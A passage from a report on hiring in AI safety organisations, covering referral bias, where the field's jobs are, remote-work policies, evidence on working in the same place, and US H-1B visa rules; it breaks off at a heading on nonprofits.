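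An experiment in Malawi gives clearer evidence that referrers pass over people they could have named. In *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2016) asked men and women to refer candidates during a firm's recruitment drive, and varied both the payment and the restrictions on whom they could choose. The sample was 767 job applicants in Blantyre and Lilongwe, according to *The Impact of Job Networks on Women's Recruitment in Malawi*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Men who were free to choose referred few women, even though men could suggest qualified women when asked specifically for a woman. Paying men according to how well their candidates performed did not change whom they chose. Women did not refer enough highly qualified women to make up the difference.

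A list of referrals therefore leaves out people no employee knows, along with some whom employees know but who weren't the first to come to mind. Asking staff a more specific question could help the second group. No change in how a Berkeley team questions its staff would bring up Wanjiru, the invented engineer in Nairobi, because none of them know her.

### A team that doubles twice

A simple calculation shows how referrals affect a growing team. Suppose a team has 20 members, 16 of whom (80%) come from one city. It doubles to 40 and then to 80, nobody leaves, and every candidate is equally good. Half of the new hires come through referrals and half through adverts. Every member is equally likely to make a referral. Members from the city refer somebody else from there 90% of the time, and members from elsewhere do so 10% of the time. Of the people hired through adverts, 20% come from the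 city.

If *s* is the share of the team from the city before a doubling, the share of referred recruits from the city is 0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*). In the first doubling *s* is 0.8, so 74% of the ten referred recruits come from the city, as do 20% of the ten who answered adverts. On average, 9.4 of the 20 recruits are therefore from the city, as are 25.4 of the 40 people on the enlarged team. Repeating the calculation for the next 40 recruits gives the figures below.

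| Team size | Share from the city, half of hires by referral | Share from the city, all hires through adverts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 40 | 63.5% | 50% |
| 80 | 52% | 35% |

When both teams have 80 people, the team that uses referrals has about 42 members from the city and the other has 28. This means about 14 jobs have gone to people from the city instead of equally good people from elsewhere.

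Referrals slow the change in this example but do not stop it. If the team kept doubling, the share from the city would settle at 25%, slightly above the 20% that adverts alone would produce. Getting within five percentage points of 25% would take seven doublings, which would bring the team to 2,560 members, more than the whole AI safety field employs. For any real team, then, the early membership matters for as long as the team is growing.

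The result depends heavily on who answers the adverts. If half of the people hired through adverts came from the city, perhaps because the team advertised mainly at local events, the city's share at 80 people would be 65% with referrals and 57.5% without them, so most of the concentration would come from the adverts. The match rate matters less. Lowering it from 90% to 70%, close to the figure for ethnicity at the financial company, reduces the final share only from 52% to 49%. Assuming that nobody leaves probably understates the effect of referrals, because referred people tend to stay longer.

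### Small research teams

Referrals very probably help applicants get hired in AI safety too. MATS applicants with a referee at a safety organisation were more likely than others to be ranked, but most ranked applicants had no such referee, so outsiders did much better there than in the oDesk simulation. The simulated employer took half of all applicants and considered only CVs and referrals, whereas a selector who also reads work samples has other ways to notice a good outsider.

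The findings on performance are harder to apply. The oDesk tasks measured whether people turned up and finished simple work, which a friend can judge well. A former supervisor has had the chance to see whether someone can choose a promising research question, but most friends have not. References from supervisors could therefore be more informative than the recommendations in these experiments, though none of the experiments tested them. The patents at high-technology firms are the closest evidence to research output, but inventive employees may have referred people into teams that were already productive, so the referrals did not necessarily identify better inventors.

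Being able to work with a particular colleague probably matters more in a three-person research group than at a large company. The slogan experiment suggests that a researcher who hires a former collaborator gets a quicker start. Two strangers would presumably catch up after some months together, so the quicker start is a better reason to hire a contact for a short project than for a permanent post.

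Keeping staff longer would help, but the likely gain is small. Suppose a team of ten normally loses two people a year, and referrals reduce departures by 14%, as they seemed to among mid-level staff at the financial company. Even if all ten had been hired through referrals, the team would avoid only about one departure every three or four years.

A team of that size could not tell from its own records whether the people it hires through referrals are better researchers. Pallais and Sands needed hundreds of workers to detect a gap of 11 to 13 percentage points in a task with a clear measure of success. An AI safety organisation might hire five people through contacts and five through adverts in a year, and one exceptional or disappointing recruit would determine which group looked better. To make the comparison, employers would have to pool several years of records, including work-test scores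 for the people they rejected.

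## Where are the jobs, and which can be done from elsewhere?

Even a candidate whom an employer knows and trusts may live in the wrong place. Much of the field's work happens in a few *hubs*, cities with many AI safety employers, shared offices and events. The two largest are London and the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Berkeley.

### Where the staff are

McAleese's 2025 headcount does not give locations, but most of the larger organisations have an obvious main office. Twenty-five of them had at least 15 safety staff each and together employed about 670 of the field's 1,100 people. The table assigns all of an organisation's staff to its main office.

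| Main office | Organisations | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Anthropic, METR, Goodfire, OpenAI, MATS, Stanford Center for AI Safety, Constellation, FAR.AI, Transluce | 213 | 32% |
| London | UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, GovAI, Apollo Research, Ada Lovelace Institute | 189 | 28% |
| Brussels | European AI Office | 50 | 7% |
| Cambridge, England | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, David Krueger's group | 40 | 6% |
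| Washington | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 20 | 3% |
| New York | AI Now Institute | 15 | 2% |
| Several places, or unclear | Apart Research, Epoch AI, PauseAI, The Future Society, AI Objectives Institute, Open Philanthropy | 144 | 21% |

The Bay Area and London account for 60% of staff at the larger organisations. Smaller groups are more scattered, with university teams in Wisconsin and Massachusetts and policy groups in Geneva and Beijing. Only about a quarter of the smaller groups' staff clearly belong to a Bay Area or London organisation. Across organisations of all sizes, the two hubs account for a little under half of staff.

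These shares are rough. The Bay Area row includes remote FAR.AI staff, and some of Google DeepMind's safety researchers work in California. McAleese lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Removing either entry would raise the hubs' share of the larger organisations to between 61% and 64%.

People with an interest in the work seem to be more spread out than the jobs. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, about a fifth of those who gave their city lived in the Bay Area, London, Oxford or Cambridge. Among the most committed, the figure was about a third. The survey is old and covers a movement that only partly overlaps with AI safety, and people often move to a hub because they have found a job there. It still suggests that an employer who hires only locally misses most of the people who might sympathize with its aims.

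### Where the vacancies are

Eight safety organisations had 69 openings on their public job feeds in June 2026, according to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026). Goodfire, the Center for AI Safety and METR, which are Bay Area employers, had 42 of them. Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and BlueDot, which have their main offices in London, had another 20. Epoch AI, which hires remotely, had five, and Eleos AI had two.

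In this count, nine in ten openings were at employers based in the two hubs. But the roster counts jobs by employer, so some of the 62 may have been open to people elsewhere. Goodfire had more than a third of the total, and one of METR's three postings was a standing invitation to register interest. The snapshot leaves out Apart Research and Palisade Research, which hire remotely, because a program cannot read their job pages.

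A broader list is less lopsided. In November 2026 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed 45 employers under AI safety and policy, tagged by the regions where they hire. Thirty were tagged for the American West Coast or the United Kingdom, and 15 for the East Coast. Sixteen were tagged "Remote, Global", but only four of those had no other location.

Fewer jobs are open to remote workers than the number of employers offering remote work suggests. The 24 employers with a stated number of vacancies had 248 in total, and those with the "Remote, Global" tag had 52 of them, or 21%. The share of listed jobs that people can do from anywhere is probably no higher than about 21%, since employers with the tag also fill office jobs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 95 of the vacancies, and none had the tag.

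The location tags are sometimes wrong, so people who search by tag will find some jobs they can't take and miss others they could. METR is tagged "Remote, Global", although it wants its technical staff in Berkeley for most of the week. ERA, which runs a fellowship in Cambridge, England, is tagged as being in Europe outside the United Kingdom.

Government jobs are concentrated too. Weronika (2026) analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on the 80,000 Hours board over three years. Public bodies placed 386 of them, mostly for jobs in the United States and Britain, and the UK AI Security Institute alone placed 215. Nationality rules further limit who can apply for many of these jobs.

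Even within one company, some jobs may give people more choice about where they live than others. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Join our team* page advertised eight posts in alignment science, interpretability and the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Seven were in San Francisco and one was in London. Of 20 posts in the teams that detect and prevent misuse, seven were "remote-friendly", including those for investigators of cyber and weapons threats. The company also described a research post in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, as remote-friendly.

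### How the hubs grew

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in McAleese's dataset, was founded in 2000 and is based in Berkeley. OpenAI and Anthropic later set up in San Francisco. Shared offices then gave small groups a reason to settle near one another. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, created Constellation, a shared office in downtown Berkeley, so that organisations could exchange knowledge. According to *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles*, an early recruitment post, people from MIRI, the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy often worked there. METR has also worked there. FAR.AI runs a second shared space in Berkeley, FAR.Labs, with about 40 members.

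A new research group can rent desks in one of these buildings and meet possible collaborators on its first day. It will also meet possible recruits. This connects the location filter to the network filter, because when a team asks its staff for names, they are more likely to think of someone who eats lunch in the building every day than someone who has only sent in a CV.

London's hub grew around Google DeepMind, founded there in 2010, and benefited from being close to Oxford and Cambridge. The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research office, opened the same year. Apollo Research's office is in the same building as LISA, according to its 2025 advert *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*.

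Hubs can attract organisations that are already based elsewhere. GovAI, for example, moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London in April 2025. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the move made it easier to work with people in government and industry, hold events and host visitors. In 2025, GovAI spent roughly $2.4 million, about a fifth of its $11.9 million total, on facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the new office.

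Policy organisations base themselves near the officials they want to inform. GovAI ran its first Washington fellowship in October 2025 and planned to expand its presence there and do more research for American policymakers. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed its federal affairs and national security policy jobs in Washington. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the EU's rules on AI, is in Brussels, so people who want to work there have to live nearby.

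Policy research is easier to do remotely than work that requires daily contact with officials. Markus Anderljung of GovAI served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for the most powerful AI models, although GovAI has no Brussels office. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, wanted a specialist in American AI policy who could work in Geneva or remotely, according to *Exciting opportunities at Principles of Intelligence, the Simon Institute, and LEEP*, a notice from July 2026.

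### What employers mean by "remote"

FAR.AI has one of the most open location policies. A 2026 advert, *Senior Research Engineer*, offers the job in Berkeley or anywhere else in the world. FAR.AI hires staff outside the United States through an employer of record, a company that legally employs them in their own country on FAR.AI's behalf.

Other remote jobs have fixed hours. In its *Recruiter* advert, FAR.AI asked for at least five hours' overlap with the working day in US Pacific or Central time. For Wanjiru in Nairobi, a nine-to-five day in Chicago runs from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. in winter. She would have to work until 11 p.m. to overlap for five hours, or until 1 a.m. if her colleagues were in California. Somebody in Bogotá could do the same job during ordinary office hours.

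Several employers state a preference for certain time zones or working hours. AI Now Institute's *Program Associate* (2026) states a strong preference for people in the US Eastern time zone. A list of vacancies that Musyimi (2026) posted on a forum includes a "fully remote" interpretability job, also with a preference for Eastern hours. Impact Ops asked for British or European hours for its recruitment role, which would suit Wanjiru far better because Nairobi is two or three hours ahead in winter. A job board tagged the same role "Remote (Global)" without mentioning hours.

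Some employers allow remote work only within one country. Anthropic, for example, listed one of its jobs on misuse as "Remote-Friendly, United States". Remote-friendly jobs can still require time in the office. In January 2026 Anthropic expected all staff to spend at least 25% of their time in an office. According to Anthropic's careers page *Shape how AI meets the world*, most staff live in the Bay Area, and some who live further away come in for one week a month.

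Elsewhere, candidates have to ask for remote work as an exception. METR (2026), a feed of the organisation's vacancies, includes a notice first posted in 2023 that describes remote work in technical roles as "not a complete dealbreaker". METR's March 2026 advert for technical staff instead requires three to five days a week in the office. Apollo Research's 2025 advert allowed partly remote work in rare cases, and a listing on the job platform Welcome to the Jungle gave Apollo's office requirement as three to five days a week. In June 2026, Jobera (2026), a site that copies adverts from employers' own systems, showed all 13 of Apollo's openings as on-site.

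OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role requires three days a week in San Francisco. Redwood Research's *Member of Technical Staff* role is based in Berkeley, but the posting doesn't give a number of days. Jobera listed a hybrid internship at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco.

The table lists employers roughly by how strongly they insist on office work, strictest first. It uses adverts and careers pages from 2025 and 2026, and the November 2026 tags from 80,000 Hours where an employer's own advert gives no rule. A dash means neither source gives one.

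| Employer | Place of work | Time in the office | Remote work | Visa sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | 3 days a week | – | Yes, by its tag |
| Apollo Research | London or San Francisco | In person by default | Rare, and only in part | Yes, for eligible roles |
| METR | Berkeley | 3–5 days a week for technical staff | Possible for technical staff, but discouraged | Likely for technical staff |
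| Redwood Research | Berkeley | – | – | Yes, by its tag |
| Center for AI Safety | San Francisco | Hybrid for at least one role | – | – |
| BlueDot | United Kingdom | – | – | Yes, by its tag |
| Anthropic | Mostly San Francisco; some posts in London, New York, Seattle or Washington | At least 25% of the time | Some posts, within the United States and with travel | Yes, for eligible roles |
| GovAI | London or Washington | – | Considered for people who have to work remotely | Yes |
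| Google DeepMind safety team | San Francisco or London preferred | – | Flexible; separate US and UK application forms | Yes, by its tag |
| Coefficient Giving | US West Coast or remote | – | Worldwide | Yes, by its tag |
| FAR.AI | Berkeley or remote | On-site or hybrid in Berkeley | Worldwide; some posts need overlap with US hours | Yes, for in-person staff |
| Epoch AI | Remote | – | Worldwide | – |

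The policies can change within a year. Apollo Research's 2025 advert was for London only and offered British visas, but by late 2026 its staff were mostly in London or San Francisco. The table also omits differences between jobs at the same employer. In its older notice, METR expected to consider operations candidates only if they could relocate, and saw "a small chance" of sponsoring a visa for a non-technical role. A foreign operations specialist therefore could not do the job from abroad or count on METR to sponsor a visa.

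An employer without a sponsorship tag may still sponsor visas. MATS has no tag, yet it tells candidates in *Senior Research Manager* that sponsorship may be possible but is not guaranteed. Sponsorship is often for people who will work in the office. FAR.AI sponsors visas for in-person staff, and METR offers sponsorship to researchers and states a strong preference for in-person work in the same sentence.

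It is easier to interview remotely for these jobs than to do them remotely. Anthropic holds all its interviews by video and accommodates different time zones, and Farquhar and Shah describe a "remote onsite" of about four interviews for their team at Google DeepMind. A candidate can therefore go through most of a hiring round at home before having to decide whether to move.

### Who cannot move, and what moving costs

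Moving is easiest for people who rent, live alone and have just finished a degree. Someone in mid-career is more likely to have a partner with a job, children at school, a mortgage or a parent who needs care. People in the field say it is short of senior people, so a rule that everyone must live near the office puts the greatest burden on the group that is hardest to recruit.

Partial attendance helps only some of these people. One week a month in San Francisco might suit a homeowner in Denver, who could keep the house and take a short flight. If Wanjiru were caring for her father, she would have to find someone else to look after him for 12 weeks a year, make 12 long round trips and have permission to work in the United States each time. A fully remote job would remove all three problems if its hours left her evenings free.

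Even a trial can require a long time away from home. METR's older notice describes an ideal trial period of one to four weeks, although its usual in-person trial is now about two days. Fellowships take longer. GovAI had about 80 people on its three-month fellowships in London and Washington in 2025, while 16 completed its part-time remote course on AI policy. Anthropic offered its safety fellowship in London, San Francisco and Ontario, or remotely within the United States. The remote option lets some Americans take part without moving but does little for people in most other countries.

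METR gives new staff a stipend for moving to the Bay Area, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research also offer help with relocation, but none of them states the amount in its adverts. A stipend can cover flights, shipping and perhaps a deposit, but not ongoing higher rent or a partner's lost income. If a partner earning $80,000 a year took six months to find a new job, the household would lose $40,000 before tax.

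Higher rent could cancel out the extra pay from moving to Berkeley. MATS offers senior research managers $160,000 to $200,000 there and £105,000 to £130,000 in London. At the exchange rate in Apollo Research's 2025 advert, the London minimum is about $142,000, some $18,000 less than the Berkeley minimum. Someone who moved from London at the bottom of the scale would lose that whole gain if their rent rose by $1,500 a month, or by less after tax on the extra salary.

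Higher rent is much easier to afford on a higher salary. An extra $18,000 a year in rent is about 6% of $285,548, the lowest salary METR advertised for technical staff in 2026, but 16% of $110,000, the bottom of FAR.AI's range for its recruiter. FAR.AI gave the same salary range for Berkeley and remote candidates, so a recruiter who stayed somewhere cheaper could keep what they saved on rent. Impact Ops and the Simon Institute, however, adjust pay for location.

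## Is there a good case for working in the same place?

Employers who insist on an office lose people like Wanjiru, but they have several reasons to do so. Newcomers may learn faster beside experienced colleagues, because much of what a good researcher knows, such as a feel for which experiments are worth running, is hard to put into words. Colleagues who see each other every day may trust each other sooner, and confidential material may be easier to protect in one building. Working in a hub also lets safety researchers meet people from other organisations by chance and puts them close to the companies whose models they study.

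Debates about these benefits often fail to distinguish between very different working arrangements. Fully remote staff can live far from the office and seldom come in. Hybrid staff work at home on some days but still have to live within reach of the office. An organisation can also have offices in several cities, where everyone works on site but close colleagues may be in different offices. Hybrid work expands the hiring pool the least, because it still excludes people who cannot move to a place such as Berkeley. Evidence that hybrid work does no harm is therefore weak support for hiring worldwide.

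### Learning from the next desk

Written comments on computer code provide some of the best evidence about mentoring. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026) followed software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Colleagues had to review each program before it went live, so the researchers could measure how much feedback each engineer received.

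Before the pandemic, some teams at the retailer's headquarters sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers whose teams sat together received 23.9% more comments per program. When the offices closed in 2020, both groups were equally far from their teammates, and most of the gap disappeared. The researchers estimated from this change that sitting together had raised feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per program. Comments from engineers on other teams did not follow the same pattern, so the teams in one building are unlikely to have just had work that needed more review.

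Younger and newer engineers gained the most from sitting with their teams. When the offices closed, young engineers from teams that had sat together lost about 2.5 more comments per program than young engineers from split teams. The researchers found no detectable effect among engineers who were neither young nor new to the company. Women lost more than men, partly because they asked fewer colleagues for feedback once they could no longer ask in person.

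The extra feedback seems to have improved the code. When the company later told staff to come in three days a week, engineers whose whole team was at headquarters became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those with distant teammates. That is a large difference, since only 3.5% of programs had such a bug. Engineers came in 1.9 days a week on average, so a team may not need full attendance to benefit. Engineers who had sat with their teams before the pandemic also wrote better code while everyone was at home, as one would expect if they had learned lasting skills.

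Sitting with their teams lowered experienced engineers' own output. While the offices were open, senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the company's main code base than senior engineers on split teams. The average engineer wrote about two a month. The gap closed when everyone started working from home.

In an office, a senior researcher spends more time teaching, which slows their own project now but produces more independent researchers later. This trade-off would be especially hard for AI safety organisations, which are already short of supervisors. The employer that provides the training may also not be the one that benefits. By the end of the office closures, almost a quarter of the engineers who had previously sat with their teams had left for better jobs, compared with a sixth of those from split teams. The retailer lost the benefit of training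 them, but if a researcher trained at one safety organisation moved to another, the AI safety field would still benefit.

Placing teammates in buildings a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback as much as placing them several states apart. Teammates who sat together also exchanged 14.5% less feedback if they had one distant teammate than if their whole team was in the building. Emanuel and colleagues attribute this to a habit of holding the entire meeting by video if anyone was away. A Berkeley team that hired Wanjiru remotely might therefore lose some of the contact between its existing members. A second remote hire would probably reduce that contact less than the first, because the meetings would already have moved online.

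### Ideas formed at a distance

Reviewing a retailer's code is very different from choosing a research question. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, studied research directly, using 20 million scientific articles and 4 million patent applications. They compared teams based in one city with teams spread over two or more.

Their measure of a breakthrough, the disruption score, is the probability that later work cites a paper but not the paper's own references, minus the probability that later work cites both. The score runs from −1 to 1. A high score suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, and a negative score suggests that it built on that work. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 human genome paper scores −0.017.

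About 28% of papers from teams in a single city had a disruption score above zero, compared with 22% when the authors were more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of that gap disappeared when Lin and colleagues adjusted for field, period, team size and differences between authors. The adjusted figures were 20.4% and 19.5%, a difference of nine disruptive papers per thousand. However, papers by distant teams received more citations on average in their first five years, which suggests that other scientists found them no less useful.

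The division of labour changed more than the results did. In nearly 90,000 papers with statements of who did what, the same scientist was less likely to help conceive the research in a remote team (51%) than in a team from one city (63%). The difference was greatest for junior people. In remote teams, the chance that two authors had conceived the research together was 33% if they had similar citation counts and 23% if one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In teams from one city, it stayed at about 34% however large the citation gap.

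This supports the argument about tacit knowledge, since a fellow who only runs experiments gets little practice at choosing them. But co-authors in different cities often have different employers, and they may talk only when the project requires it. The leader of a safety team could make sure that a remote member joins its planning meetings every week.

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav ran experiments comparing video calls with meetings in person. According to Andrews's *Thinking Inside the Box* (2022), an account from Stanford's business school, they first asked teams in a laboratory to think of new uses for a frisbee and for bubble wrap. Teams that met in person produced 15% to 20% more ideas than those on video. The researchers then repeated the exercise with 1,490 engineers at a multinational company, who proposed real products. Engineers who met in person again produced about 15% more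 ideas, and their ideas were more original. Brucks and Levav think video calls lead to fewer ideas because people staring at a screen let their minds wander less.

Meeting on video did not make the engineers worse at choosing among their ideas. Scientific American reported that the ideas they finally submitted were equally good in both groups. A research group that pursues only its best idea might therefore lose little by meeting on video, but one that wants many different proposals would do better in person. It could get that benefit by meeting in person a few times a year.

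Brucks and Levav also analysed how participants spoke to each other and found as much trust on video as in person. But each team in their experiments worked together only briefly. The retailer's engineers, who worked together for months, asked 48% more follow-up questions about their code when they sat near their teammates, which suggests that people become more willing to admit what they don't understand.

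### What happens when people stay at home

Hybrid work has the strongest evidence in its favour. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 1,612 graduate employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company with which one of the researchers was affiliated. For six months, staff born on odd-numbered dates could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came in every day. In the hybrid group, 4.8% quit, compared with 7.2% of the others. The reduction was especially large among women and people with long commutes.

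The researchers found no difference in performance reviews or promotions over two years, nor in the amount of code engineers wrote. Before the trial, managers expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6%, but afterwards they thought it had raised productivity by 1%. Safety organisations that rely on their managers' impressions of remote work could also be underestimating how productive it is.

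These findings conflict less with those from the retailer than they first appear to. Everyone at Trip.com still came in on the same three days. They had been with the company for 6.4 years on average, against 1.4 years for the retailer's engineers, so they had less to learn from colleagues sitting nearby. Counting lines of code would also miss a change in quality, and at the retailer quality and quantity moved in opposite directions. The results for reviews and promotions are more reassuring, because two years should be long enough for some damage to people's development to appear.

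The US patent office provides a better test of letting people live far away. From 2012 it allowed examiners who already worked mostly from home to move anywhere in the contiguous United States. Managers and the examiners' union agreed a monthly quota, so people who wanted to move had to wait, and the length of the wait was unrelated to their performance. In *Work-From-Anywhere*, Choudhury, Foroughi and Larson (2021) used these delays to estimate the effect on 831 examiners, and found that output rose by 4.4% with no increase in rework.

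The comparison was with working from home near the office and going in about once a week, not with working in the office full-time. The examiners had also volunteered, had spent at least two years in the office before going remote, and did a job that required little coordination. An experienced researcher writing up their own results works in much the same way, but a new recruit on a five-person team does not.

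The more recent *Remote Work, Employee Mix, and Performance* (Aksoy, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) examined a Turkish company that sent its 3,500 call-centre staff home in March 2020 and kept them fully remote. Agents later handled over 9% more calls an hour than before the pandemic, and customers were more satisfied. Almost all of the gain came from existing employees getting faster.

The company also hired different people. The share of women among its agents rose from 50% to 76% in three years, and it recruited more graduates and more people from small towns, without raising pay above the minimum wage. Because it changed nothing else about the job, this is good evidence that a location rule had been keeping people out. Aksoy and colleagues also cite Hsu and Tambe (2025), who found that remote vacancies on an American platform for start-ups attracted more experienced applicants for skilled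 jobs, and safety employers are short of such people.

Some of the Turkish recruits started just before the lockdown and trained in person, while others started just after it began and trained at home. Those who trained in person were more productive in the long run and less likely to leave. The first weeks of a pandemic were a bad time to start any job, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a remote employer could reasonably bring new staff together for their first few weeks, if the staff can get permission to travel.

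### What a city adds

A team can sit together in any city, so none of this favours the Bay Area in particular. The case for a hub depends on the other organisations nearby. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, used records of 109,846 inventors to measure the value of such neighbours. The ten largest computer science clusters contained 69% of American inventors in that field. When inventors moved to a city with a large cluster in their own field, they produced considerably more patents, and better ones. Moretti followed the same people over time, so the result can't be explained only by better inventors living in bigger clusters.

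It is unclear whether a safety researcher's cluster is the Bay Area's few hundred AI safety specialists or its far larger number of machine-learning engineers. If researchers benefit mainly from being near other engineers, Seattle or Toronto might serve them almost as well. If they need other safety specialists, they have little choice beyond the existing hubs. Patents are also an imperfect guide to a field that publishes much of its work for anyone to use.

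Defenders of the Bay Area argue that safety researchers need to live near its AI companies to influence and recruit the people who build the most advanced models. The same argument supports London, where Google DeepMind is based. It is most persuasive for people whose work depends on regular contact with a company, such as those negotiating access to an unreleased model. Researchers who study the inner workings of publicly available models can work elsewhere, for example in Nairobi.

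None of these studies measured leaks or thefts, so they cannot settle the argument about information security. A company can control who enters its building and which machines connect to its network, but it has less control over an employee's home. The need for such control varies by job. Anthropic's remote-friendly posts for investigators of weapons threats suggest that it does not consider an office essential for all sensitive work. An employer worried about security could limit what remote staff can access before ruling out remote work altogether.

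### The argument for more hubs

Some people in the field agree that working in the same place is useful but want AI safety hubs in more cities. They point out that Denver, Atlanta, Montreal and other cities have many technology workers but no hub. A shared office in such a city could house new organisations, independent researchers and remote staff of organisations elsewhere. Experienced people with families could then change careers without moving, and people who would otherwise never found an organisation could start one.

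The research on proximity supports part of this proposal. A whole team in Montreal would get the same benefits from sitting together as a team in Berkeley. A lone remote worker at a shared desk in Denver would have company, and perhaps some useful conversations, but would still be far from their teammates. New hubs should therefore do more good if organisations place whole teams in them.

Advocates of more hubs also worry about groupthink, where members of a close-knit group converge on the same views and stop questioning them. They say researchers in Britain and the Bay Area already have noticeably different priorities, and that the disagreement improves the work in both places. This is an impression, and the priorities could differ for other reasons, such as the British government's large role in London. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Virtual Collaboration Won’t Be the Death of Creativity*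 argues that people feel less pressure to conform when they meet online. That may help within a meeting, but the advocates are worried about a whole community whose members share offices, friends and funders.

The finding that teams in one city produce more disruptive papers can be consistent with the groupthink argument, because a team can benefit from working closely together while the field benefits from having teams that rarely meet. Several hubs with different views would allow both.

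The advocates acknowledge that new hubs have drawbacks. Running one well takes a lot of time from people who could be doing other valuable work. Few organisations want to be the first in a city without a safety community, but the community will not grow until some arrive. A new hub might also draw people away from places where they would have been more productive. If the benefits of clustering are large enough, a new hub could do more harm than good, even after counting the benefit to people who could not have moved to an existing one.

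A similar argument took place in 2022 about effective altruism as a whole. Critics of the Bay Area proposed starting new projects on the US East Coast, which has more leading universities, is closer to Washington, DC and Europe, and has better public transport. They made an exception for existing groups, especially those working on AI safety. Their opponents replied that each organisation was in the Bay Area because the others were, so one that left alone would lose those connections and gain little. According to one community member, MIRI had considered moving to Bellingham, a small city in Washington State, to save money, but dropped the idea because it needed the community around it.

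### A better team or a wider choice

Working in the same place makes sense for a single employer if it raises recruits' output enough to make up for having fewer people to choose from. Suppose an organisation could choose among 10 qualified researchers for an office job and 40 for a remote one, and that researchers' output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40% of the average. The best of 10 would typically be 1.54 standard deviations above the average and produce 1.62 times as much as an average researcher. The best of 40 would typically be 2.16 standard deviations above the average and produce 1.86 times as much. Working in the office would have to raise the local researcher's output by 15% to close the gap.

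That calculation assumes that the employer can tell who is best. In MATS's records, application scores explained only about 18% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. An employer that chose no more accurately would get 42% of the expected advantage (the square root of 0.18), and the office would need to add only 8%. The table also gives results for an organisation with five posts to fill.

| Posts to fill | Office benefit needed if selection is perfect | Office benefit needed if selection is as accurate as MATS's scores |
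|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 8% |
| Five | 26% | 13% |

A wider pool is worth more to an employer with several vacancies, because filling them all from a small pool would mean hiring weaker candidates. It is worth less to an employer with poor selection methods, which would benefit from improving its work tests before advertising worldwide. All four figures would be lower if researchers differed less in ability.

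No study has measured how much an office adds to a safety researcher's output. At the retailer, experienced engineers wrote more code when they were away from their teams, so an office could add nothing to the output of someone senior who works alone, or even reduce it. It probably helps a newcomer a lot. Employers also have less need to search widely for newcomers, since they already turn most of them away.

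The retailer followed this logic. More than half of the engineers it hired while its offices were open were under 29, compared with less than a third while they were closed. A safety organisation that went fully remote might likewise stop hiring beginners, which would leave the field with fewer senior researchers later.

If junior staff had to work in the office while senior staff lived where they liked, the juniors would have nobody experienced beside them. Remote work therefore suits a senior researcher with their own project much better than one whose main job is to supervise fellows in Berkeley.

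## How do US immigration rules affect a job offer from a safety organisation?

An employer that wants a foreign researcher in its Berkeley office needs the US government's permission, and three sets of officials usually have to agree. The employer files a petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that checks whether the job and the candidate meet the rules for a particular visa. An officer at an American consulate then interviews the candidate and decides whether to issue the visa. At the airport, a border officer decides whether to let the candidate in.

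Published approval rates usually cover only the petition, and an applicant whose petition is approved quickly may still wait months for a visa interview. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned in December that some consulates had moved that month's H-1B interviews to as late as summer 2026, because officers needed time for new checks on applicants' social media. A few visa holders are also refused entry at the border. According to Caixin Global's *The Absurd Reality of Rejecting Foreign Scholars at the Border* (2026), China's foreign ministry said in April 2026 that border officers in Seattle had questioned about 20 scholars with valid visas and turned them away.

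### The H-1B lottery

The H-1B visa is for jobs that normally require a degree in a particular field. It lasts up to three years, and employers can extend it to six. The law provides 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American institutions (Ramesh, 2026, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*). Demand exceeds supply, so USCIS holds a lottery each March, and the winners can start work in October at the earliest. An employer that finds the right person in April, just after one lottery, has to wait about 18 months for them to start, even if it wins the next lottery.

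The lottery now favours better-paid jobs, under a rule from DHS (2025) that took effect on 27 February 2026. The Labor Department divides the wages for each occupation and area into four levels. A job at the top level gets four entries and a job at the bottom gets one, according to the visa blog MU Visa Advisor. DHS received nearly 17,000 comments on the proposal but changed nothing. It refused to give extra weight to "critical sectors", so working on AI safety does not improve anyone's chances.

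Suppose each entry has a 15% chance of success. A job at the lowest wage level gets one entry, so its chance is 15%, while a job at the highest level gets four, so its chance is 48% (1 − 0.85⁴). The true figures depend on how many employers enter at each level, but the gap will be wide. A senior researcher at an AI company should have a much better chance than a junior communications officer at a policy group in the same city.

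An employer with an office abroad can also use the L-1 visa to transfer managers and staff with specialised knowledge who have worked for it overseas for at least a year. This could suit Apollo Research, which has offices in London and San Francisco, but a group whose only office is in Berkeley cannot use it.

### Which nonprofits can skip the lottery

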